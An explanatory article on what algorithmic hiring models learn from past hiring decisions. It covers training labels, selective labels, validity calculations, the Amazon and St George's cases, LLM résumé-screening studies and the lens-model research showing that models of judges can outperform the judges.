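# What hiring models learn when they are trained on past hiring decisions

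## How past hiring decisions become training data

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to find, score, rank or reject job applicants. The simplest tools are filters, such as one that rejects every applicant without a driving licence. More complex tools use a statistical model to score a résumé or a recorded interview. To build many of these models, a developer collects an employer's past applications and their outcomes, and a program searches them for patterns that separated the successful applicants from the rest. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) judged in *Hiring as Exploration*, a study of résumé screening at a large American company, that most hiring algorithms on the market work in roughly this way, though few vendors publish the details.

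Nobody has a good count of these models, and the official figures cover something broader. The US Census Bureau's business survey asks about AI use in 15 business functions, including human resources (Grundy and Breaux 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Using this survey, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%. Adopters most often named sales and marketing (52%), strategy (45%) and IT (41%). They named human resources less often than IT, so at most about 7% of all firms used AI for any personnel purpose, of which hiring is only one.

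Surveys of employers that recruit in volume report far higher numbers, partly because they count more kinds of tools. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 94% of respondents in the US, the UK and Germany used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates, a definition broad enough to include keyword filters. They also point out that job platforms such as LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter rank applicants with machine learning, so a small firm can depend on a model it did not choose.

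The British evidence is just as mixed. The CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, described the adoption of many recruitment technologies as "fairly limited" in its *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026*. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, took evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers with automated recruitment probably let software make some decisions without meaningful human involvement. Those employers volunteered, so the finding doesn't show how common this is nationally.

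### One application and the records it leaves

The survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) divides hiring into sourcing, screening, selection and evaluation. Sourcing covers advertisements, searches and recommendations, and determines who applies. People who never saw the advertisement do not appear in the employer's data.

Suppose a graduate does see it and applies for an analyst's post at the company that Li and colleagues studied, where about 200 people apply for each opening. The online portal breaks her résumé into a fixed set of fields, such as degrees, subjects and past employers, and recruiters generally see neither a cover letter nor the résumé's layout. A full-time recruiter who will never meet her uses those fields to decide whether to invite her to an interview. Recruiters at this company reject 95% of applicants at this stage.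 They probably decide quickly, since recruiters in a separate study of software engineering jobs, which Li and colleagues cite, spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé. Each applicant is then recorded as interviewed or not interviewed.

If the recruiter invites the applicant to a first interview, she works through a business or data problem. If she does well, she returns to meet the people she would work under. The hiring team then grades her on a set rubric, which covers technical skill, communication and "cultural fit", and votes on whether to make an offer. Her file records any offer and, if she accepts, a hire. Nine in ten interviews at this company end without a hire, so an opening that draws 200 applications and leads to about ten interviews produces one new employee.

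Once she is at work, a supervisor rates her, the company promotes her or passes her over, and at some point she leaves. Employers feed these records back into hiring. Fabris and colleagues describe a loop in which a dismissal shortens an employee's tenure, and the models that screen the next round of applicants are often trained to predict tenure.

### Four labels

A label, or training target, is the recorded result that a model is trained to predict. The file on those 200 applications contains four obvious choices for the label.

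| Label | Applicants with a label | Successes | Whose judgment it records | Who has no real label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed or not | 200 | 10 | The recruiter who screened the file | Nobody who applied |
| Hired or not, with everyone not interviewed counted as a failure | 200 | 1 | The recruiter for 190 applicants, the hiring team for 10 | The 190 whom nobody interviewed |
| Hired or not, interviewees only | 10 | 1 | The hiring team, plus the candidate's own answer to an offer | The 190 whom nobody interviewed |
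| A later measure of work | 1 | Depends on the measure | A supervisor, or the worker who stays or leaves | The 199 whom the company did not hire |

The interview label exists for every applicant and is easy to collect, but it records only the recruiter's opinion. A model fitted to it is purely decision-trained. Its score estimates the chance that this company's recruiters would have invited the applicant, though the screen that shows the score to a manager may well call it "fit" or "match".

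A training set can also count everyone who was not hired as a failure. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp, 2020) illustrates the good and bad cases in a training set with "past hired and rejected candidates." A hire is closer to what the employer wants than a pass at the first step is. But a recruiter rejected 190 of the 199 failures in the example at that step, and nobody knows how they would have done in an interview. Most of what a model can learn from this label is therefore the recruiter's screening decision.

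Restricting the hire label to interviewees removes that problem. The label then reflects the judgment of people who spent hours with the candidate and graded the answers on a rubric. They still make that judgment before the candidate has done any work. A candidate who declines an offer also counts as a failure unless the developer uses offers instead of hires as the label. Li and colleagues ran their analysis with both labels.

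Only measures taken after hiring, such as performance ratings and length of service, relate to the job itself, and they are also the scarcest. At the rates above, the 88,666 applications in Li and colleagues' data would yield about 4,400 interviews and 440 hires, and the researchers had performance ratings for only a small set of the people hired. Employees who leave before their first review have no rating. Ratings also reflect the supervisor's opinion, and length of service depends as much on the worker's other options as on how good the worker is.

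### Selective labels

Statisticians use the term selective labels for outcomes known only for people selected by an earlier decision. Hiring produces such labels, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other cases from medical testing, credit and financial auditing. A bank, for example, never learns whether a person it refused a loan would have repaid.

A model trained on past hiring decisions can use every applicant's record, but it learns to predict those decisions rather than job performance, which is known only for the people hired. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) shows the effect of missing outcomes in simulations patterned on a child-maltreatment hotline, where staff decide which calls to follow up and the outcome is visible only for those calls. Hiding the outcomes of the other calls reduced the accuracy of every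 method except the model fitted to the staff's decisions, which did not change because every call has a decision.

A developer can try to fill the gap by assuming that a rejected applicant would have fared like an interviewee with the same recorded characteristics. That holds only if the recruiter used no information missing from the data. Li and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable at the company they studied, because recruiters there never meet applicants and see little beyond the portal's fields. But those recruiters can see whether someone went to Wisconsin or Michigan, while the researchers' data include only a coarser grade for the university. The assumption would be much harder to defend at a company where recruiters phone applicants before deciding whom to interview.

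Missing labels can also lead a model to favor the group that a biased manager held to a higher standard. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), a theoretical analysis, considers a manager who demands a higher predicted productivity from Black applicants than from white ones. The manager hires fewer Black applicants, and those hired have met a higher standard. A model trained on the productivity of the people hired then predicts higher productivity for Black applicants, and it would hire more of them as the manager's bias grows. The effect reverses if the developer instead labels every rejected applicant a failure, because the manager's rejections then count as evidence against Black applicants.

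### What fitting a model means

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, distinguish two programs that people often treat as one. The "trainer" uses past data to produce the "screener", which scores each new applicant. A person has to choose the trainer's objective, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress how sensitive the result is to that choice.

Li and colleagues' conventional model is a fair example of how training works. Each past applicant is a row of characteristics with a label. The training algorithm gives every characteristic a weight, adds up the weighted characteristics for each applicant and turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the recorded labels as closely as possible. A penalty on large weights drives the unhelpful ones to zero, which keeps the model from fitting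 chance patterns in the data. The model uses the final weights to screen new applicants. More elaborate models replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, but they are also trained to match the labels.

A general language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can rate résumés without any record of the employer's own interviews or hires. Its developer trained it to continue text from an enormous body of writing and then to follow instructions, so an employer can paste in a job description and a résumé and ask for a mark out of ten. The rating draws on whatever the training text contained about jobs and the people in them, including prejudice. Morelli (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Talent Assessment and Selection*, a white paper for American work psychologists, warned that models trained on text contain that text's historical biases. If someone trains the language model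 further on the employer's past interview decisions, it becomes a decision-trained model like any other, though larger.

### Validity, and what it buys

A vendor may truthfully report that a model predicts the interview label very well, but this shows that the model agrees with recruiters, not that it picks good workers. In personnel psychology, the criterion is the measure of job success that a selection method is meant to predict, such as a supervisor's rating or sales per month. Validity is the correlation between that criterion and the selection score or the recruiter's judgment.

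A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together. To calculate it here, each person's score and performance are expressed as distances above or below the average, in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average). The correlation is the mean of the products of these two numbers, and it lies between −1 and 1. A validity of 0 means that the score has no straight-line relationship with performance, and 1 means perfect prediction. At .19, people who score one standard deviation above the average perform, on average, .19 of a standard deviation above it.

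The criterion, such as a supervisor's rating, also contains error. If two supervisors rate the same workers, the correlation between their ratings is one measure of the criterion's reliability. When supervisors disagree, part of each rating depends on who gave it, and no selection score can predict that part. Researchers therefore often divide the observed correlation between selection scores and ratings by the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is .64, an observed correlation of .24 is divided by .80 and becomes .30. The corrected figure estimates how well the score predicts performance itself rather than one supervisor's view of it.

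Small correlations are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into people. The selection ratio is the share of applicants whom the employer selects. Suppose an employer ranks applicants on some score and hires the top 10%. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, the cut-off lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average, and the people above it average 1.755. (That number is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, .1755, divided by the selection ratio, .10.) The expected performance of the hires, in standard deviations above the average applicant, is the validity times that average:

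- validity of .19: .19 × 1.755 = .33
- validity of .42: .42 × 1.755 = .74

Based on recent research, the typical hire beats about 63% of applicants when interviews are unstructured and about 77% when they are structured, with the same questions and scoring for everyone. Random selection would give 50%, and a perfectly accurate score would give 96%.

The selection ratio matters as much as the validity. With a validity of .19, an employer that hires half its applicants gains only .15 of a standard deviation in performance, while one that hires a single person from 200 gains about .55. Weak judgment can therefore be useful to an employer that is very selective. These figures hold only if the best scorers accept their offers, performance rises linearly with the score, and the validity applies to the whole applicant pool, not just to those who reached an interview.

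A model trained on past hiring decisions takes its labels from judgments that may sit near the bottom of this range, and researchers disagree about how valid the resulting model is. One view is that it copies the recruiter's weak judgment and applies it to every applicant at once. An older line of research on human judgment suggests that a model of the recruiter can predict performance better than the recruiter does, because it gives a fact the same weight in every file, while a person's weighting drifts with fatigue and mood. Others think the recruiter's decision is the wrong thing to predict and would train on later outcomes, such as interview results or job performance, although these labels exist for far fewer people.

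## The view that models copy recruiters' weak judgment

The copying view starts from the fact that training rewards a model only for agreeing with the recruiters whose past decisions it learns from. The training algorithm never checks whether a characteristic is relevant to the job. According to *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, a 2019 Brookings Institution article, algorithmic screening tools "faithfully attempt to reproduce past decisions."

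Suppose a company's recruiters invite 8% of applicants who list a rowing club and 5% of otherwise similar applicants who don't, although rowers are no better at the work. Rowing helps to predict the invitation, so the model gives it a positive weight. Suppose also that people who once worked in a call center do unusually well in this job, but recruiters ignore that experience. It doesn't help to predict the invitation, so its weight ends up at or near zero, and the model repeats both of the recruiters' mistakes.

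More data won't stop a model from copying recruiters' weak judgment. Training on 88,000 applications instead of 1,000 only gives the developer a more precise estimate of the recruiters' taste. Deleting sensitive fields is not enough either. Upturn (2018), a civil rights group that studies technology, warned that predictions based on past hiring decisions can reproduce inequity even when a tool ignores race, gender and age. Fabris and colleagues point out that a résumé contains substitutes for those fields, such as names and spoken languages.

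Most people who make this argument are worried about discrimination, but it applies to poor judgment of any kind. A model learns recruiters' preference for rowers in the same way as it learns their preference for men. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) makes the general argument that if an organization adopts a tool trained on inferior labels, the quality of its decisions will fall to that of the labels.

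### Why a high test score is no defense

Developers test a model on records that they kept out of training. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen applicant whom the recruiters advanced above a randomly chosen one whom they rejected. An AUC of .5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But the same recruiters produced the test labels, so in the rowing example, a developer who removed the weight on rowing would see the AUC fall.

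Lebovitz and colleagues saw the problem in medicine, where they spent 11 months watching managers at a health care organization try out five AI tools. The developers of a breast cancer tool had announced that it beat every expert in a test. But they had taken the correct answers from a panel of radiologists who each looked at a single mammogram, rather than from biopsies and patients' later health. The test therefore showed that the tool matched the panel's readings very well, but not how accurately it detected cancer. Lebovitz and colleagues add that the popular label in human resources is whether a candidate passed all the interviews.

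From 1982 to 1986, St George's Hospital Medical School in Britain used a program built from its past admissions data to choose which applicants to interview. The school let the program do the first screening after its choices matched the admissions panel's 90–95% of the time, according to *Incident 43* in the AI Incident Database. In 1986 two lecturers reported that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European names. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote in *A blot on the profession*, a medical journal editorial reprinted in the database, that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The program presumably learned this prejudice from the panel's decisions.

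Hiring vendors still report how well their models predict employers' decisions. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software. Their 2025 paper, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, compares Eightfold's Match Score model with general language models on about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs. A candidate counted as successful after reaching a milestone such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. Match Score, trained on hiring data, reached an AUC of .85, while the best language models, given only the résumé and job description, reached .77.

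The test was sound in the usual ways, since Match Score had seen none of the test records and its training data came from an earlier period. Match Score also gave high scores at much more even rates across racial groups than the language models did, so a vendor can train a model on hiring data without reproducing every gap between groups. But the comparison included no record of how well anyone did the job, so it shows only that a model trained on hiring decisions predicts them better than models without that training. Zhao and Wei (2026) give a similar caution about the whole field in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of research on recruitment AI, where they warn that better results on a company's private records don't prove better hiring.

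### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known example of the copying problem is a tool that Amazon abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, using five anonymous sources who knew the project.

A team in Edinburgh began the work in 2014. It built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from ten years of past résumés, most of which came from men. The models gave little weight to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as writing various kinds of code. They favored verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and résumés from graduates of two all-women's colleges.

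By 2015 Amazon knew that its hiring tool's ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. Engineers edited the programs to treat certain terms neutrally, but they could not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team working on the tool by the start of 2017. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations.

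This story doesn't prove that a model copied biased recruiters, though people often tell it that way. Dastin does not report which label the engineers used. If the label was "hired", the penalty on "women's" probably did reflect past decisions. But the engineers may instead have searched for résumés that resembled the old ones, and then the word would have scored badly because few women had applied. Goodman reads the case this second way in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union. She argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce, which can happen even if no recruiter was biased.

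Dastin's sources also said that the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and that the results were almost random by the time Amazon closed the project. A model that copied Amazon's recruiters well would at least have picked people those recruiters liked. The case is strong evidence that a model can absorb cues unrelated to the work, but weak evidence that a model ends up exactly as good or bad as the recruiters whose decisions it was trained on.

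### What vendors say they train on

Whether the copying argument applies to a product depends on its labels, which vendors rarely describe in detail. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues read everything they could find on the websites of 19 vendors of algorithmic assessments, mostly questionnaires, games and video interviews. Eight built assessments from data on a client's past and current employees, and generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales or length of stay.

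By that account, these models were trained on outcomes, so the copying argument does not apply to them directly. Recruiters still influenced them, because the data covered only people the company had already hired. Raghavan and colleagues note that this skews the search toward candidates who resemble current staff. Most of the websites also did not make clear whether the vendor had checked its predictions.

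Résumé scoring tends to stay closer to the recruiter's own decision. DataRobot's *Score Incoming Job Applicants*, a guide from a company that sells machine learning software, suggests two possible targets: whether a recruiter passed the applicant on to the hiring manager, or the hiring decision itself. A model trained on either target is a decision-trained model. Eightfold describes Match Score more vaguely, as "supervised learning on hiring data", but in its own test it counted interviews, offers and hires as success.

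According to their sellers, some newer products don't learn from an employer's past decisions. The payroll company ADP explains in its *Profile Relevance FAQ* (2026) that its score measures how closely a résumé matches the job posting, using models that turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. The job site Indeed advertises a screening tool that scores applicants against criteria the employer defines. With these tools, people's judgment comes in through the list of requirements, which someone writes before anyone has applied. A poor list will produce poor scores, but the tool does not learn earlier recruiters' unspoken preferences.

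### Testing a model without recruiters' decisions

Researchers can test how well a model matches résumés to a list of requirements without asking recruiters for the right answer. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for general language models in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They criticize earlier studies, including the Eightfold comparison, for judging language models by their agreement with human ratings or past hires. They argue that this is a poor baseline because human decision-makers also make invalid and biased choices.

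The researchers instead created résumés whose order of merit they already knew. They collected 186 job advertisements and had a language model sort the qualifications in each into required and preferred, then write a basic résumé that met exactly the required ones. They made better candidates by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and worse candidates by removing one to three required ones. They also made pairs of equally qualified candidates who differed only in wording and in signs of race and gender, such as a name or an award. They checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with errors.

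Nine language models then compared the résumés in pairs, choosing one candidate or declining to choose. Where the table gives two figures, the résumés came from two different language models. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three qualifications apart | Declined to choose between equals |
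|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .87–.93 | .99 | .95 |
| GPT-5 | .83–.90 | .98–.99 | .98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .82–.88 | .98 | .99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | .74–.82 | .96–.99 | .37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .73–.84 | .95–.99 | .75 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | .66–.73 | .91–.95 | .90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .64–.67 | .73–.81 | .18 |
| GPT-4o mini | .50–.59 | .86–.97 | .72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .44–.50 | .76–.88 | .96 |

Picking at random would identify the better candidate half the time. Llama 3.3 70B did worse than that on some close pairs, mainly because it declined to choose. For most of the models, more than four in five errors were refusals to choose rather than picks of the weaker candidate. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the weaker candidate in about two thirds of its errors. On real résumés that people had posted online, the share of correct choices fell by .09 on average.

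Castleman and colleagues' "criterion validity" is the share of choices a model gets right, not a correlation with job performance, so a score of .90 can't be compared with the .19 for unstructured interviews. "Better qualified" here means meeting more of the advertisement's requirements. The best models are good at picking the better-qualified applicant, and since larger and newer models were generally more accurate, models released since then should do better still. But a model can score well even if the requirements don't predict good work, and the researchers say that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for real validity. The study therefore judges models against the employer's written opinion instead of the recruiter's decision. This matters in practice because, as Castleman and colleagues describe, LinkedIn and the recruiting software company Greenhouse now sell tools that score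 applicants against qualifications a recruiter has specified.

### How much of the weakness passes to the model

A simple calculation puts a number on the copying argument for models trained on hiring decisions. Suppose recruiters' judgments correlate .19 with performance, which is the validity of an unstructured interview. (A recruiter who sees only a résumé may do no better.) Suppose also that the model's scores correlate .8 with those judgments. An applicant who scores one standard deviation above average on the model is then, on average, .8 of a standard deviation above average in the recruiters' judgment. If the model is linked to performance only through the recruiters, that applicant's expected performance is .8 × .19 = .15 of a standard deviation above average. The model's validity is therefore .15, a fifth lower than the recruiters' own. An employer that hired the top 10% of applicants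 by this model would gain .27 of a standard deviation in performance, compared with .33 if it relied on the recruiters.

The calculation assumes that the model's score is related to job performance "only through the recruiters", meaning that once you know what the recruiters thought of an applicant, the score doesn't help you further predict how well that person will work. The two correlations do not establish this.

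To see what they do establish, split the model's score into a part that follows the recruiters' judgment and a part that doesn't. Split performance in the same way. The two leftover parts can themselves be correlated, and if c is that correlation, the general formula is:

validity = (.8 × .19) + c × √(1 − .8²) × √(1 − .19²) = .15 + .59c

The multiplication rule holds only when c is 0. Since c can be anything from −1 to 1, the model's validity can be anything from −.44 to .74. A model that agrees closely with weak recruiters could in principle be worse than choosing candidates at random, or better than any selection method in use.

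The extremes are not realistic. To reach .74, the part of the score that the recruiters' judgment doesn't explain would have to track everything about performance that the recruiters missed. But if c is just .065, the model's validity is .19, the same as the recruiters', and any higher c makes the model more valid than they are. Defenders of the copying view therefore need a reason to think that c is close to zero, and the fact that recruiters produced the labels is not enough.

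### The reply from consistency

One reason c might be above zero is that recruiters are inconsistent. A recruiter who invites an applicant on Monday morning might reject the same résumé on Friday afternoon. Each label therefore reflects partly the recruiter's usual way of weighing a résumé and partly their mood or fatigue at the time. Nothing in the résumé predicts that mood or fatigue, so a model fitted to thousands of labels can't learn it. The model learns something closer to the recruiter's usual weighting, without the day-to-day swings. The lens model equation, from psychology, separates how good a judge's weights are from how consistently the judge applies them.

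If the swings are unrelated to performance, the recruiter's judgment is a noisy version of the model's score, and the recruiter's validity is .8 times the model's. The model's validity is then .19 ÷ .8 = .24, which is higher than the recruiters' .19. Under the copying view, the same two correlations give the model a validity of .15.

Which figure is closer to the truth depends on why recruiters depart from their usual weighting. The lower figure is right only if those departures correlate about .11 with performance. They would have to reflect useful information, such as something the recruiter noticed in the application that the data leave out. If they reflect none, the model improves on the recruiters it learned from.

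A model's consistency does not correct errors that recruiters make every time. If recruiters always favor rowers, the labels will reflect that preference, and the model will apply it to every applicant.

Not every model is consistent. A model that reads fixed fields, such as the one Li and colleagues built, gives the same score whenever the fields are the same, but a language model that reads the whole résumé may not. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) presented the same candidates in several styles and layouts without changing their qualifications. When only the presentation changed, the most accurate system they tested, based on Llama 3.1 8B, reversed 29.6% of its choices between pairs of candidates, and Mistral 7B reversed 41.4%. These small models weren't trained on any employer's decisions, but an employer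 that fine-tunes a similar model on recruiters' choices can't assume that it has removed their inconsistency, because the model may add some of its own.

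## The view that a model of the recruiter predicts better than the recruiter

Long before hiring software existed, psychologists found that a formula fitted to an expert's judgments often predicted the outcome better than the expert did. They called the method judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical technique of the same name. A researcher asks a judge to rate a set of cases, fits a weighted sum of the recorded facts to those ratings, and uses the formula in the judge's place. The fitting uses no information about how the cases turned out. A hiring model trained on recruiters' past decisions is built in much the same way, with the decisions as the ratings, so this research is the main reason to expect such a model to predict better than the recruiters it learned from.

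Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later the US vice-president, proposed using linear models to analyze "what is on the corn judge's mind". Goldberg (1970) made the standard argument in *Man Versus Model of Man*, writing that a clinician "has his days". A formula fitted to many of the clinician's judgments removes this day-to-day variation. It also leaves out any useful knowledge of the clinician's that it can't express, so it predicts better than the clinician only if the variation reduces accuracy by more than that knowledge improves it.

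Goldberg tested this view on 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics, all with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Each had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated each patient from these scores alone, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg then fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings.

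The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnosis, and the typical formula's predictions correlated .31. The formulas were more accurate than their psychologists in 86% of pairs. When Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate, so the advantage was not just a result of testing the formulas on the patients used to fit them. In one of the seven samples, though, the psychologists did clearly better than their formulas (.20 against .13).

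Replacing the psychologists with models of themselves gained only .03. That is about a sixth of the gap between the psychologists and the best possible weights, which were fitted directly to the diagnoses and reached .46.

### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the result with an equation that Tucker had published in 1964. It belongs to the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which a person judges something they can't observe directly by way of cues that they can. For a recruiter, the cues are the facts in the application and the hidden thing is future performance. The researcher fits two weighted sums to the same cues, one to predict the judge's ratings and one to predict the outcome. The equation then splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

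ra = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- **ra** is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judgments and the outcome.
- **Re** is how predictable the outcome is. It is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the cues, so no other set of weights on those cues can beat it.
- **Rs** is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the formula fitted to them. It is 1 if the formula reproduces every judgment.
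- **G** is the quality of the judge's weights, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the best proportions.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas miss. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the usual weighting in the right direction, for example by spotting a strength that the recorded cues leave out. (It is not the c of the copying calculation, which concerned the model's score.)

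If we replace the judge with the formula fitted to the judge's ratings, consistency is 1 by definition, so √(1 − Rs²) is 0 and the second term disappears. The formula's validity is then G × Re.

Suppose recruiters weight the facts in an application fairly well (G = .6), those facts can predict performance with a validity of at most .40 (Re = .40), the recruiters' consistency is .8, and their departures from their usual weighting contain no useful information (C = 0). These values are illustrative and were chosen to match the .19 validity of unstructured interviews.

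| Who ranks the applicants | Calculation | Validity | Gain from hiring the top 10%, in standard deviations of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiters | .6 × .40 × .8 | .19 | .33 |
| A model of the recruiters | .6 × .40 | .24 | .42 |
| The best weights for the same facts | .40 | .40 | .70 |

The model predicts a quarter better than the recruiters without any information about performance. It still falls well short of a model with the best weights, because the recruiters' weights, which it applies perfectly, are only fairly good.

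### Dividing and multiplying by the same number

When C is 0, the recruiters' validity equals the model's validity times Rs. The model's validity is therefore the recruiters' .19 divided by Rs, or .24. Under the copying view, it would be .19 times Rs, or .15.

The lens model equation quantifies that disagreement. If the model's validity is only .15, then G × Re is .15, and the first term of the equation is .15 × .8 = .12. The recruiters' validity is .19, so the other .07 has to come from the second term, which requires a C of about .12. The copying view therefore implies that more than a third of the recruiters' accuracy comes from choices that their usual weighting doesn't explain.

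The model can predict better than the recruiters even when C is slightly above 0. With G, Re and Rs as in the example, the recruiters' validity rises with C and passes the model's .24 when C is about .09. In Goldberg's data C averaged .08, and the break-even point was about .13. It was higher than in the example because his psychologists were less consistent (Rs = .77) and the outcome was more predictable. Most of the formulas therefore predicted better than the psychologists, even though the psychologists knew something the formulas missed. Whether recruiters' unexplained choices contain noise, bias or real information is a separate empirical question.

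Rs is also a slightly misleading measure of consistency, because it reflects how well a weighted sum fits the judgments. Suppose a recruiter cares about degrees only for junior posts and always applies that rule. A simple weighted sum would miss the rule, so Rs would fall below 1 even though the recruiter was consistent. Goldberg cited ten years of research in which weighted sums predicted judges about as well as the judges' own reliability allowed. This suggests that most of what those formulas missed was inconsistency.

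*"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes an early hiring study in which Roose and Doherty (1976) had 16 insurance agency managers each judge 200 profiles from company files, with 66 facts per profile. On cases not used to fit the formulas, Rs, the correlation between a manager's judgments and the formula's predictions of them, ranged from .45 to .70. Dividing a manager's validity by .45 would more than double it, which is hard to believe. Rs was probably low partly because 66 weights were estimated from only 200 profiles, so a low Rs can reflect a poor formula as well as an erratic manager.

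### Many recruiters in one model

An employer's records usually contain the decisions of many recruiters, and a model trained on all of them learns a blend of their weightings. Goldberg's data give some idea of how this affects accuracy. He averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, and the average correlated .35 with the diagnosis, compared with .28 for the typical psychologist and .31 for the typical formula fitted to one psychologist's ratings. A formula fitted to the average did slightly worse, at .33, because averaging had already removed most of the random error.

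A company can't easily have 29 recruiters read every application. But if applicants are assigned to recruiters more or less at random, a model fitted to all the recruiters' decisions should come close to the formula for the average recruiter. In Goldberg's study, the equivalent formula gained .05 over the typical individual, compared with .03 for a model of one person.

Pooling cancels only the errors on which recruiters differ. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of their judgments will also weight it wrongly.

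### Random weights do almost as well

Goldberg's comparison leaves open where the gain comes from. The formula might have captured the judge's expertise, or any reasonable formula might have done as well simply by treating every case alike. To separate the two, Dawes and Corrigan (1974) compared models of judges with formulas whose weights a computer had drawn at random. They fixed only the sign of each weight, so that a better test score, for instance, always counted in a student's favor. They drew 10,000 sets of weights for each example and averaged the results, which Dawes reprinted:

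| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights, tested on new cases | Best weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
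| Later faculty ratings, judged by an admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| The value of ellipses under an invented rule | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

The model beat the judge in all five studies, but random weights did about as well as the models overall, and equal weights beat the models every time. Of the five, the study of an admissions committee is the closest to hiring. The committee's ratings had a validity of .19, and a model of its judgments raised that to .25. Adding up test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college, each on the same scale, reached .48. The .19 is a rough estimate because only 23 students had usable committee ratings.

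Equal weights work because a weighted sum changes little when its weights change moderately. Suppose two unrelated facts predict performance equally well. If recruiters give one of them twice the weight of the other, G is still .95. If they ignore one entirely, G falls to .71. If they weight both correctly but give the same weight to an irrelevant third fact, such as rowing, G is .82. If they give the two useful facts equal weight but count one against the applicant, G is 0, because the error on one cancels the correct weight on the other.

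Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing which variables to look at and knowing whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them. His advice was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". On this account, a recruiter's past decisions are useful because they show which facts matter and in which direction. A developer could learn much of that by asking the recruiters instead of training a model on their decisions.

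That shortcut is harder with résumés. The judges in the table worked with three to 11 facts that researchers had already picked as relevant, and it was usually obvious whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. A résumé model may use thousands of terms, and nobody knows in advance whether "captained" or "volunteered" should count for or against an applicant. The model has to learn this from the labels, so it learns the recruiters' mistakes about direction along with their knowledge.

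Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. Libby (1976) asked 43 bank loan officers to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of the officers classified 72% correctly. After Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had a few extreme values, 72% of the models beat the officers they modeled. The result can therefore depend on how the researcher prepares the data. The simplest formula, a single ratio of assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

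### How large the gain is across many tasks

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The version published in 2008 analyzed 249 tasks. The average judge had a validity of .55, and the average model of a judge had a validity of .64. The judges weighted the information well (G = .81) and their consistency was .80. C, the correlation between what the linear models of the judgments and of the outcomes left unexplained, was only .05.

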